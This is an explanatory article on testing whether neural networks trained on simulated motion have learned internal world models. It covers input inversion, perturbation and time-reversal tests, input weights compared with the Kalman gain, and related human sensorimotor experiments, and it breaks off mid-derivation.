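# Testing whether a neural network trained on simulated dynamics has learned an internal world model, by inverting and perturbing its inputs

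## What an internal world model is and how changing the input can reveal one

A neural network trained on simulated dynamics is a program that learns to predict motion from examples generated by another program, a simulator. The simulator starts from a law of motion, such as Newton's law of gravity, and calculates each object's path step by step. During training, the network receives the first part of a trajectory and predicts the next point, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions come close to the simulator's. Researchers like this setting because they wrote the law into the simulator, so they know exactly what there was to learn and can test whether the network learned it or predicts well for some other reason.

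A planet circling a fixed sun is a typical case. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, simulated such orbits by solving

d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r**/|**r**|³,

where **r** is the planet's position measured from the sun, G the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. The equation makes the planet accelerate towards the sun, more strongly the closer it is. To continue an orbit from some moment, one needs the planet's position and velocity at that moment and nothing earlier. These quantities are the state: whatever fixes what happens next under a given law. Velocity need not appear in the data, since two positions a short time apart give it. The law is the same for every orbit, while the state differs from orbit to orbit and from moment to moment.

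Each simulated orbit had 100 positions. Liu and colleagues gave the network the first 50 and had it predict the other 50 by feeding its own outputs back to it, a procedure called a rollout. Errors can build up in a rollout because an error at one step carries into the next input. In one version, the errors often grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training inputs made the rollouts much more stable.

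### What counts as a world model

The idea of predicting with an internal model of the world is older than neural networks. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds a small-scale model of external reality and tries out alternatives on it before acting (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *The Flip Test*). Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a similar model for video games. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action, and a small controller chose the actions. They then replaced the real observations with predicted lists and trained a controller entirely inside this "dream". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the ordinary use of a world model as a loop in which a new observation corrects the internal state after each step.

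Ha and Schmidhuber built a world model into their system as a labelled part. The question is whether an ordinary trajectory predictor, which has no such part, has developed a world model through training. Here, a network has a world model if it produces its outputs using an internal representation of a system's state and learned rules for how that state changes. These rules are called the network's learned dynamics.

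Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a precise test for the first half of this definition, the representation of the state. They cut the network at an intermediate layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into a set of internal activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into the output. Let α be the process of observation that turns the world w into an input, and let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, say a ball's height and velocity. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, such as a weighted sum, recovers that description from them:

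g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In other words, the network's computation passes through a state space that an outsider can read.

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the description from the raw input, since otherwise the data already contained it. It is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers the description from the output, since otherwise the task required it. It is "causal" only if the second part of the network uses it. Their example of a causal model is a text predictor trained on product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the program wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote unfavourable text.

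The "learned" condition is hard to meet for simulated motion. If a network receives two successive heights of a ball, the velocity is roughly their difference divided by the time step, which is already a weighted sum of the inputs. Finding velocity among the activations is therefore very weak evidence that the network learned to represent it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make a more general point with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If the state of a system has n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will usually contain a smooth, one-to-one image of the whole state. A reasonably long input therefore provides almost everything needed to represent the state, but the network still has to learn the law governing how the state changes. Their criteria deliberately cover only the representation of a state, not the simulation of what follows from it,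 so tests of learned dynamics have to go further.

### Why accurate prediction does not settle the matter

A table that lists every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board would predict the board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it is unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game.

A network can also predict orbits accurately without learning the force law. Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on the same kind of data and varied how many past positions each could use. With two past positions, the network's activations encoded the gravitational force. With a hundred, they encoded the shape of the ellipse, and the network continued the curve. The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long forecasts, so choosing by prediction error would have selected the network without the force law. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary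 but not sufficient". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a network that predicted orbits accurately. When they briefly retrained it to output forces, those forces bore no resemblance to Newton's law.

Similarity scores for video can be even more misleading. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten video generators with simulated footage. A video that only repeated the first frame scored better than all ten on standard measures of visual similarity.

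A good forecast therefore has at least four possible explanations. The network may read the state from its input and apply a learned law, and its forecasts should then also be accurate for states that training never covered, to the extent that the law is right. The law may also be wrong, so a poor forecast doesn't prove that the network lacks a world model. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) measured falling balls in generated videos and found an implied gravity between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth.

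The network may instead predict something close to what followed the most similar example in its training data, which is known as case-based generalization. Where the training examples lie close together, these predictions can be almost indistinguishable from the law's.

A third possibility is that the network produces roughly the same output whatever the input. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) describes one representative case, a video generator that produced almost no acceleration when asked for a quarter, three quarters or ten times normal gravity. After further training, its motion followed the requested value. In *PhysResponse*, Li and colleagues found the same pattern across ten generators. The gravity in the video hardly rose or fell with the gravity in the prompt (rank correlations between −0.13 and +0.16, against +0.77 for physically correct videos). When asked for the Moon's gravity, the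 model that was most accurate on gravity produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², which is more than the Earth's.

Finally, the network may extrapolate the input without using any law, by continuing a line or repeating a pattern. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) reduces pattern repetition to a simple algorithm that takes the last few values of a series, finds their closest match earlier in the series, and copies what followed it. On 135 simulated chaotic systems, this algorithm beat several leading general-purpose forecasting networks. One of those networks, Chronos, often copied in much the same way, while others drifted towards the average of the series, which is closer to a fixed habit.

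Real networks probably mix a world model with shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal representation of the board but still relies on brittle shortcuts for many predictions. A test should therefore be able to show that a network has partly learned a world model.

### Ways of changing the input

A network with a good world model needs both its input and its learned dynamics to make a forecast. To predict the path of a thrown ball, for example, it takes the ball's state from the input and applies the law of motion it has learned. When the forecast is correct, there is no sensible way to say how much of it is due to each. Asking which one the network follows makes sense only when the two imply different outputs, for instance when the input shows a ball hanging motionless in mid-air for several frames. A conflict test is a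 test built around such a disagreement.

Researchers have several ways to produce disagreements, or at least to pull the rival explanations apart:

- Inversion reverses the input in sign, in space or in time. Sign inversion turns a reading of +3 into −3. Spatial inversion mirrors a scene or turns it upside down. Time inversion presents the frames in the opposite order, and if the input lists velocities as numbers, their signs have to change too.
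- A small perturbation nudges one quantity and leaves the rest alone. It needs a control, such as a nudge of equal size that should make no difference to the outcome.
- Substitution replaces part of the input with something else, as when Ha and Schmidhuber put predictions in the place of observations.
- Withholding removes observations for a while, so that the network has to continue from its last state. A rollout is the extreme case.

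All of these work best when the changed input is compared with the original. Luo and colleagues point out that a video model can produce the same convincing clip for two scenes whose true futures are opposite, and a judge who scores each clip alone for plausibility will not notice. *GeoFlip Preview* (2026), a benchmark built on the same idea, argues that paired conditions test more directly whether a model uses the features of the scene that determine the outcome.

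One could instead look for the state inside the network. That helps, but Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of the state can be recovered from the activations, recovering one does not show which the network uses. Changing the input and watching the output tests this more directly, although a complete lookup table would pass every such test. Such a table is possible for tic-tac-toe, but for continuous motion it would need infinitely many entries, so an input far enough from the training data should reveal a network that relies on one.

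In machine learning, "inversion" can also mean searching for the input that yields a chosen output, which is called input reconstruction here. The gravity figures in *PhysResponse* come from this kind of search. Li and colleagues replayed each scene in a simulator with different values of gravity and kept the value whose motion best matched the generated video. This measures a model's output, whereas input inversion changes its input.

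### A ball turned upside down

Suppose a network has learned from simulated throws in which gravity pulls towards the bottom of the screen at g = 9.8 m/s², with no air resistance and no floor. Its input shows a ball thrown upwards at v = 5 m/s. After t seconds the ball is vt − ½gt² above its starting point, which is 5 − 4.9 = 0.1 m after 1 second. We then turn the input upside down, so that the ball leaves at 5 m/s towards the bottom of the screen, and have the network predict the ball's position after 1 second.

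| How the network arrives at its output | Upright input | Upside-down input |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change and gives its usual output | +0.1 m | +0.1 m |
| Mirrors the whole scene, gravity included | +0.1 m | −0.1 m |
| Reads the new velocity, keeps gravity pointing down the screen | +0.1 m | −9.9 m |
| Continues at constant velocity | +5.0 m | −5.0 m |

The first three networks give identical outputs for the upright input, and no amount of upright testing at this speed would distinguish them. When the input is turned upside down, their outputs are spread over 10 metres.

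The table has no row for an imitator of training cases because its output depends on the training set. A ball thrown up at 5 m/s passes its starting point again after 1.02 seconds, moving down at 5 m/s. If the simulated throws ran for a little over two seconds, the training set contains the upside-down case and its continuation, and the imitator will output −9.9 m, just like a network that has learned gravity. If the throws stopped after one second, the nearest case in the training set is a slower fall. The tester therefore has to know what the training data covered.

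The answer −9.9 m is right if someone really threw the ball downwards. If someone turned the camera upside down instead, the right answer is −0.1 m, because the throw was the same and only the picture changed. The input may contain evidence of which happened. Two frames show the ball's velocity but not how it changes. Three frames, a tenth of a second apart, show both. If the camera was upside down, they show a descending ball that slows, covering about 10 cm less in the second interval than in the first, as if gravity pulled up the screen. A network that outputs −9.9 m from three such frames has applied the law it learned even though part of its input contradicts that law.

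An output of −5.0 m would be ambiguous. A network that assumes constant velocity would produce it, but so would one that weights the learned law and the input equally, since −5.0 is the midpoint between −9.9 and −0.1. The input weight, here one half, is closely related to the Kalman gain that engineers use to blend predictions with measurements. The upright run distinguishes the two explanations, because a network that assumes constant velocity outputs +5.0 m there.

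The ambiguity between −0.1 m and −9.9 m comes from the law. A law is symmetric under a transformation if its equation keeps the same form afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) describes such symmetries as mapping solutions of a theory onto other solutions. If the law has the symmetry, the inverted input therefore has one correct continuation, which is the inverted version of the original one. The ball's equation is d²y/dt² = −g. Reversing the sign of y gives d²y/dt² = +g, which is a different law. Reversing time leaves the equation unchanged, because time enters twice and the two minus signs cancel. If the network sees the throw played backwards from its starting point, −9.9 m is therefore the only correct answer, and it is also where a ball in free flight would have been one second earlier. Air resistance would break the time-reversal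 symmetry, because drag slows a moving ball but would have to speed it up in the reversed film.

Gravity has no preferred direction, and the encyclopedia lists its laws as unchanged by both spatial reflection and time reversal. The ball seems to be an exception only because its equation keeps the Earth fixed below the screen. If the Earth is inverted too, −0.1 m becomes the only correct answer. Orbits avoid the problem because the sun sits at the origin, so changing the sign of **r** changes both sides of the equation alike. Even for orbits, the kind of inversion matters. According to NIST, the American standards institute, reversing every coordinate in three dimensions is equivalent to a mirror reflection followed by a half turn, whereas on a flat simulated plane it is only a half turn. An inverted input has one correct answer only where the law is symmetric under that inversion. Elsewhere,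 a tester must specify whether the inversion represents a different throw or the same throw seen through an upside-down camera before marking an output wrong.

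## Measuring and weighing the input against the learned dynamics

When an input contradicts the dynamics a network has learned, an experiment can measure how much each influences the output. The right balance between them has to be calculated, because it depends on how reliable each is. For example, a network that follows its input closely will do badly if the sensor behind that input has failed.

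### The input weight

Suppose a network tracks an object that moves along a line. Given the earlier readings, its learned dynamics imply that the object is now at +10. The experimenter reverses the sign of the latest reading, so that it becomes −10, and records the network's estimate of the position. The input weight is

w = (output − output implied by the learned dynamics) / (output implied by the input − output implied by the learned dynamics).

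An output of +10 gives w = 0, and −10 gives w = 1. An output of +6 gives w = (6 − 10)/(−10 − 10) = 0.2.

The formula needs both reference outputs, and the one for the learned dynamics is harder to obtain. The true law is a poor substitute because the network may have learned a slightly different one. Suppose the true law predicts +10, the network's own dynamics predict +8, and the reading is −10. A network that ignores the reading will output +8, but using +10 as the reference gives w = 0.1 instead of 0. With a reading of +6, which is a smaller conflict, the same mistake gives w = 0.5. Withholding the reading and recording what the network predicts is a safer way to get the reference. Larger conflicts also reduce the error in w, but they move the input further from the training data.

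Averages can also mislead, because the mean w is 0.5 both for a network that outputs +10 in half of the trials and −10 in the other half, and for one that outputs 0 every time. Experimenters therefore need to look at w trial by trial. A value outside the range from 0 to 1, such as 1.2 for an output of −14 or −0.2 for an output of +14, means that neither account fits. If the output has several dimensions, such as a position on a plane, it can also fall off the line between the two references, and w then describes only the part of the change along that line.

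### Sensitivity to small changes

A simpler measure doesn't require reference outputs. The experimenter changes the input slightly and divides the resulting change in the output by the change in the input. For a very small change, this ratio approximates the derivative of the output with respect to the input, called the local sensitivity. If a network always blends its prediction and the reading in fixed proportions, its sensitivity to the reading equals w. Most networks don't use fixed proportions, so a sensitivity measured around one input may not hold for a large change such as an inversion.

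Sensitivity alone does not show that a network has learned physics. In the earlier example of the ball thrown upwards, an extra 1 m/s raises the predicted height after one second by 1 m, both for a network that has learned gravity and for one that assumes constant velocity, although their forecasts differ by 4.9 m. A network that copies its last reading has a sensitivity of 1 but has learned no dynamics. Low sensitivity can also be correct, since a box in the middle of a table stays on the table even if someone shifts it by a millimetre. This is why Luo and colleagues add control changes of equal size.

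### How much weight the input deserves

The standard way to weigh input against dynamics comes from the Kalman filter, a 1960 method for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy readings. It predicts the next state from the current estimate, corrects the prediction with the next reading, and repeats.

In one dimension, the correction takes only a few lines to derive. Let P be the variance of the prediction's error, which is its average squared size, and R the variance of the reading's error. Assume that both errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with each other. The filter moves from the prediction towards the reading by some fraction K of the gap:

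estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

K is therefore the filter's input weight. The error of the estimate is (1 − K) times the prediction's error plus K times the reading's error, so its variance is

V = (1 − K)²P + K²R.

V is smallest where its derivative with respect to K, −2(1 − K)P + 2KR, equals zero. Solving for K gives

K = P/(P + R).

This fraction is the Kalman gain. It rises when the prediction is uncertain and falls when the readings are noisy. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026), which applies the filter to language models, notes that it is the best estimator that is linear in the readings, and that it gives exactly the answer probability theory prescribes if the errors follow a bell curve.

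Suppose the prediction is +10 and the inverted reading is −10. If P = 1 and R = 4, then K = 0.2 and the estimate is 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +6. If P = 4 and R = 1, then K = 0.8 and the estimate is 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6. The correct estimate for the same prediction and reading can therefore be positive or negative, so judging a network's output requires knowing how reliable its predictions and readings are.

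The right weight also changes over time. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) gives the full set of equations. In one dimension, if the dynamics multiply the state by F at each step and random disturbances add a variance of Q, the variance of the next prediction is F² times the variance of the current estimate, plus Q. Each reading reduces the uncertainty, but disturbances keep adding to it between readings, so for many systems the first reading after a long gap deserves more weight than one in a steady stream.

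### When the gap is too large for noise

After the correction, the variance of the estimate is PR/(P + R), which is 0.8 in both examples. This variance does not depend on the gap between prediction and reading, so it would still be 0.8 if the reading had been exactly +10.

But noise alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 20. If the prediction and the reading differ only by their random errors, the gap has a variance of P + R = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so 20 units is about 9 standard deviations. Errors that follow a bell curve would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion billion readings. A failed sensor, or something having moved the object, is a far more likely explanation.

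Suppose one reading in a thousand is faulty and faulty readings are spread evenly over a range of 100 units. Faults would then produce a reading near −10 more than ten trillion times as often as ordinary noise would, so an estimator that allows for faults should ignore the reading. The table compares such an estimator with the Kalman filter for P = 1 and R = 4, with the prediction always at +10.

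| Reading | Gap | Kalman filter's estimate | Its input weight | Estimate allowing for faults | Its input weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 2 | +9.6 | 0.20 | +9.6 | 0.20 |
| +2 | 8 | +8.4 | 0.20 | +8.5 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 10 | +8.0 | 0.20 | +9.1 | 0.09 |
| −10 | 20 | +6.0 | 0.20 | +10.0 | 0.00 |

If something has moved the object, the best estimate is close to −10 instead. When sudden displacements are as common and as haphazard as sensor faults, a single reading cannot distinguish the two explanations. The output with the smallest expected squared error is then 0, halfway between the two estimates, although the object is almost certainly not there. An input weight of 0.5 can therefore result from two equally likely explanations as well as from two equally reliable sources.

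The next reading will usually distinguish a temporary sensor fault from a displaced object, because it should return to near the prediction after a temporary fault but stay near −10 if the object has moved. An estimator that has to choose one position should use the likelier explanation and revise it if later readings disagree. The exact sign reversal is also evidence for reversed wiring over haphazard faults, since reversed wiring would produce a reading this close to −10 about 18 times as often. A reading from a sensor with reversed wiring is still useful because flipping its sign gives +10.

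### People reaching in the dark and catching balls in orbit

In *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) applied the same arithmetic to how people keep track of a hand they cannot see. Eight men made 300 movements each. In each trial, the participant saw his arm for two seconds before the light went out. He then moved his hand along a straight line until he heard a tone, and marked where he thought his thumb was. In some trials, a motor pushed with or against the hand's movement. Participants overestimated how far they had moved, and the error rose to 0.9 cm after one second, then slowly declined.

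The brain could rely on sensations from the muscles and joints, on the commands it has sent to the arm, or on both. To combine them, it would need an internal model that predicts how the arm responds to a command. Wolpert and colleagues simulated all three possibilities, and only the combination, modelled as a Kalman filter, reproduced the rise and the decline. At the start, the participant has just seen his hand, so P is small and the filter relies on its prediction. Errors then accumulate, and over the first second the weight shifts towards sensation. Wolpert and colleagues had to assume that the internal model exaggerates the effect of force on the arm to obtain an overestimate, so the rise and decline of the curve are better evidence for the filter than the overestimation itself. *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004) varied the uncertainty of the feedback directly and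 found that people combined it with learned expectations roughly as this kind of calculation prescribes.

In weightlessness, the input conflicts with the learned dynamics. McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts catch a 400-gram ball aboard the space shuttle. According to Faint's summary in *NeuroWatch* (2001), the ball started 1.6 m above the hand and moved down at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 m/s. On Earth, people turned the forearm in anticipation about 200 milliseconds before contact. In orbit, where the ball did not accelerate, the astronauts' biceps activity peaked earlier relative to contact.

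We can calculate the two reference outputs by assuming that a catcher starts moving when the ball seems to be 200 milliseconds away. A catcher who uses only the visible speed will start 200 milliseconds before contact. One who expects Earth's gravity will assume that a ball at 0.7 m/s covers 0.7 × 0.2 + ½ × 9.8 × 0.2² = 0.34 m in that time, and will start when it is 0.34 m away. In orbit, that is 480 milliseconds before contact, or 280 milliseconds earlier than the first catcher. At 2.7 m/s, the difference is only about 70 milliseconds, so the slowest ball gives the clearest test.

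The balance also shifted during a single catch. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes how the astronauts began to turn the forearm too early, then turned it back, possibly because they could see that the ball was late. They still caught it. By the fifteenth day their movements were smoother, but they still started too early. The paper calls gravity a "strong prior", an expectation so reliable on Earth that it outweighs contrary evidence from the senses. In the Kalman filter, this corresponds to a P close to zero. The effect may last much longer than two weeks. Focus on Belgium's *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (2026) reports that astronauts in one study still gripped objects too tightly after several months on the International Space Station.

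Besides learned gravity, the catchers were influenced by visual cues to which way was down. Faint mentions that the shuttle's laboratory had a recognisable floor, ceiling and overhead lighting. In *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that separated several such influences on how precisely people judge the duration of a movement. Pictures of the surroundings accounted for 43% of the response, the observer's own orientation for 37%, and the direction of the target's motion for 20%. A single input weight would not have shown these separate contributions, because it compares only two sources.

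Practice can change the output without changing the learned dynamics. In a laboratory version of the catching task, people had to punch balls that appeared to fall at constant speed. Jörges and López-Moliner report that performance improved for five or six trials, then stopped improving before it reached the level for normally accelerating balls. The results fit an unchanged expectation of gravity combined with a later start. The participants waited as long as their reactions allowed, which left less time for the wrong prediction to affect their timing. An input weight calculated from that timing would have risen even if their expectation of gravity stayed the same.

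### Do trained networks find the right weights?

Akram and Vikalo tested whether networks learn Kalman-like weights without having the filter built in. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on trajectories from many randomly chosen linear systems, then supplied readings from a new system without further training. The predictions closely matched those of a Kalman filter designed for that system. Small transformers with short inputs behaved more like ordinary regression, which fits a formula to the readings without estimating a hidden state.

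A network can produce good estimates without tracking uncertainty as the filter does. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which carry internal numbers from one step to the next, to estimate a quantity that loses a quarter of its value at each step and also receives random disturbances. The variance of the reading noise differed between trials, ranging from 0.25 to 1.25, and the networks were not given it directly. For a filter given the noise level, the ideal gain settles at about 0.71 for the quietest readings and 0.38 for the noisiest. The networks estimated the quantity accurately, even at noise levels not used in training.

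Kalburge and Lengyel then trained other networks, called probes, to recover from these internal numbers the full range of likely states that an ideal estimator would calculate. The probes did much worse on the trained networks than on a "copycat" network that only stored the last 13 readings, and they got worse as training went on. The trained networks had apparently learned a workable way to combine readings without representing the uncertainty that justifies it. A network that weighs ordinary inputs well may therefore not do so in an unusual conflict.

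A network could match the Kalman gain perfectly without computing it. In a system with fixed, known noise levels, the gain depends on how many readings have arrived and not on their values. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) shows that a network can therefore store the gains in a table and look them up by time step. In Kalburge and Lengyel's system, with a reading noise of 1 and an initial variance of 1, the first gains are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.43, after which they barely change, so a few entries would be enough. Changing the noise level halfway through a sequence would reveal such a network, because its gains would stay the same.

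Some evidence suggests that the components of the filter can arise without training to predict. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained recurrent networks only to remove noise from Bach's compositions. They then froze the networks and trained a simple readout of their internal states to predict the music. They conclude that prediction had emerged from the denoising task, and found that the networks' responses to input were proportional to the prediction error, which is the gap that a Kalman filter multiplies by K.

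Engineers often avoid the uncertainty by building part of the filter into the network. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) warns that a recurrent network without this structure has to learn prediction and correction implicitly, which takes more data and makes it sensitive to changes in the noise or the dynamics. KalmanNet, as described in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), keeps the filter's equations and uses a recurrent network only to supply the gain, so the weight on each measurement can be read directly. Designers can also set the balance between model and measurements through training. In *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026), state estimators trained with a larger R relied more on the model of the system and followed the noisy state less closely.

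### Does an inverted input simply break the network?

An inverted input may lie so far outside the training data that the network's response reflects a breakdown rather than a balance between two sources. In the example of +10 and −10, the gap is 20 units. If the gap in training has a standard deviation of 2.24, even a billion training readings will rarely contain a gap much larger than 13 or 14 units, so training has not determined how the network responds to a gap of 20. An output of +6 might show that the network still blends the two sources as it did in training, or it might be an accident.

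One reply is to add a matched control, an input that is equally unusual but contains no conflict. Where the law is symmetric under inversion, the experimenter can invert all the earlier readings along with the latest one, so that the prediction also becomes −10. If the network handles this correctly, unfamiliar signs alone cannot explain what it does when only the latest reading is inverted. Lacquaniti and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design in which people had to intercept a moving target. The scene was either upright or upside down, and the gravity acting on the target was independently normal or inverted. People did better when the two agreed, even if both were inverted, so inverting the scene was not enough to spoil their performance.

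The pattern of errors can also be evidence against a breakdown. Senot, Zago and colleagues (2012), in *When Up Is Down in 0g*, report that people normally respond slightly earlier to a ball from above than to one from below, whatever the ball's true motion, and that this difference reversed during the weightless phases of an aircraft's flight. A general failure should have made the timing more erratic, and it is hard to see why it would have reversed the bias. Each weightless phase followed a phase of unusually strong gravity, and Jörges and López-Moliner favour the explanation that the balance organs of the inner ear responded to the sudden end of that phase as if gravity now pulled upwards.

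Experimenters can also increase the conflict gradually, starting with gaps that were common in training. If w stays constant or changes smoothly as the gap grows, the result for a large gap is easier to trust. A sudden change does not prove that the network has broken down, because the estimator that allows for faults also stops using the reading once the gap passes about 10 units. Its output then settles on one of the two references. A network that has broken down is more likely to give scattered outputs or values of w outside 0 to 1.

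Finally, the inverted value can stay within the training range. If training covered positions from −50 to +50 evenly, then −10 is as common in the training data as +10, and only its combination with the earlier readings is new, provided the simulator never moves an object 20 units between readings. Experimenters could add occasional faulty readings to the training data, but the test would then measure whether the network had learned to handle faults rather than how it responds to a conflict that training never covered.

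## Running simulated trajectories backwards

Time reversal flips the order of the positions in a trajectory and the sign of any listed velocities, which changes the network's input without introducing unfamiliar positions. For example, an object recorded at 0, 3 and 5 metres in successive seconds is moving right and slowing down. After reversal, it appears at 5, 3 and 0 metres, moving left and speeding up.

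Whether anyone can detect the reversal depends on what slowed the object. A ball slowed only by gravity looks just as natural in reverse, but a puck slowed by friction on a table seems to start moving by itself. Friction turned the puck's energy into heat, which is random motion of the molecules in the puck and the table. The laws for those molecules are also reversible, so the reversed film does not strictly break any law. But the molecules would all have to push the puck the same way at once, and there are far too many of them for that to happen.

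Frictionless motion, such as a planet's orbit, gives no clue to which way time is running. A network that has learned the law of motion should therefore predict orbits equally well in both directions. If it does much worse on the reversed orbits, it has probably learned that the planets in its training data orbited in one direction.

### Guessing which way a film runs

Molecules sometimes push a very small object along the path a reversed film would show, so it can be hard to tell whether a film of the object is running forwards or backwards. Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019), in *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, used this uncertainty to test whether networks could learn the physics behind the direction of time. They simulated small systems in contact with a heat bath while an outside agent changed one setting, such as a magnetic field, from A to B. They also simulated the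 change from B to A and played those recordings backwards. Every film therefore showed the setting going from A to B, so the network could not identify the reversed films from the setting alone. The network received the whole film as a table of numbers and had to output the probability that the film was running forwards.

Statistical physics gives the correct probability. Let W be the work the agent does on the system in the film, and ΔF the difference in free energy between the two settings, which is the least work the change requires on average. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is the typical energy of a random thermal kick. If a coin toss decided which process to run, the odds that the film runs forwards are e^((W − ΔF)/kT) to 1, and therefore

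P(forward) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT)).

If W equals ΔF, the probability that the film is running forwards is 50%. It rises to 73% if W exceeds ΔF by one kT, and to 99.3% if W exceeds it by 5 kT. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so if a puck loses even a thousandth of a joule to friction, the film's direction is almost certain. The best strategy is to guess "forwards" whenever W exceeds ΔF, and no other detail of the film can make the guess more accurate.

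The simplest system was a particle in a fluid, pulled along by a spring-like force with a moving centre. The particle tends to lag behind the centre in forward films and run ahead of it in backward films. The work is a weighted sum of the particle's positions plus a constant, so it can be calculated by logistic regression, a very simple network that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

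The other systems were rings of ten spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). In one version, the agent reversed a magnetic field, and the work depended on the sum of the spins at each moment. In the other, the agent changed the coupling between neighbours, and the work depended on the products of neighbouring spins, which no weighted sum of single spins can reproduce. Seif and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies small filters to neighbouring entries, for this second version. The table gives the spin results at three temperatures, coldest first.

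| System | Network | Accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragged particle | Logistic regression | 84% | 84% |
| Spins, changing field | Logistic regression | 80%, 61%, 57% | 81%, 63%, 58% |
| Spins, changing coupling | Logistic regression | 67%, 50%, 50% | 89%, 60%, 56% |
| Spins, changing coupling | Convolutional | 89%, 59%, 54% | 89%, 60%, 56% |

The last column is needed to judge the accuracy of 57%, which would otherwise look like a near failure. The networks that could represent the work came close to the optimum, and their output probabilities closely matched the formula for individual films. This match is partly due to their design, because the function that turns the weighted sum into a probability has the same form as the formula. When Seif and colleagues replaced that function with others, the outputs matched the formula less closely but still followed its general shape.

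### What inspecting the network adds

High accuracy does not prove that a network calculates the work, so Seif and colleagues tried input reconstruction. They froze the network's weights and picked a trajectory it could not classify, with an output near 0.5. They then used gradient descent to adjust the trajectory's entries in small steps that moved the output towards 1 (forwards) or 0 (backwards). After each adjustment they rounded the spins to up or down, and they allowed at most one spin to flip per time step.

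The reconstructed films agreed well with the physics. For example, the spins should flip after the field reverses in a forward film and before it reverses in a backward one. A network that relied on meaningless details of its training films could have produced quite different films. However, the researchers added the rounding and the limit on flips, so the network only partly accounts for how realistic the films look.

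The weights are stronger evidence. Seif and colleagues reduced each film to two series, the sum of the spins and the sum of the products of neighbouring spins, and trained logistic regression on both. The network relied mainly on the sum of the spins when the field changed, and on the sum of the products when the coupling changed. In both cases the weights agreed with those that the formula for work requires.

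At a low enough temperature, forward and backward films look so different that logistic regression classified them with 100% accuracy, but the work implied by its output was wrong. It was much further from the physics than the network with 57% accuracy. The logistic regression relied on which way the spins pointed about halfway through the film, when they had already flipped in one kind of film but not the other. Its training data contained almost none of the ambiguous films from which it could have learned the work.

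### Following a reversed signal and generating one

These networks evaluated complete films and did not have to predict anything. There are two ways to test a predictor on a reversed trajectory. It can receive the true values at each step and predict the next one, or it can continue the trajectory from its own output. *An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation* (Lu, 2026) shows that success at one-step prediction does not imply success at continuing the trajectory.

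His example is the Lorenz system, a standard case of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The Lorenz system's trajectories wind irregularly around a two-lobed shape called the attractor. Trajectories that start near the attractor are drawn towards it. Two that start close together on it soon separate, but both stay on it. The equations imply that a small cloud of starting points loses volume at a rate of 10 + 1 + 8/3 ≈ 13.7, which shrinks it by a factor of about 860,000 in one unit of time. Changing the sign of all three derivatives reproduces the trajectories backwards, but the cloud then grows by the same factor, so tiny errors drive a trajectory off the attractor.

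Lu trained two reservoir networks on the same simulated Lorenz trajectory, one forwards and one backwards. A reservoir network has fixed random connections, here among 500 units, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the units' activity into an output. The two networks had identical connections and settings, and each learned from 25,000 successive values. Both tracked the true signal closely while they received it as input. When Lu instead fed each network its own output, the forward network kept the trajectory's two-lobed shape for the 80 time units shown, while the reversed one developed a large oscillation.

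More training or a larger network might seem to be the remedy. Lu proves that for exact reversal neither can help. Suppose a generator runs without input and has an internal state z, and a readout π turns that state into a point on the Lorenz attractor. To generate the reversed motion, it must satisfy

π(state reached from z after time t) = the point where the Lorenz trajectory through π(z) was a time t earlier.

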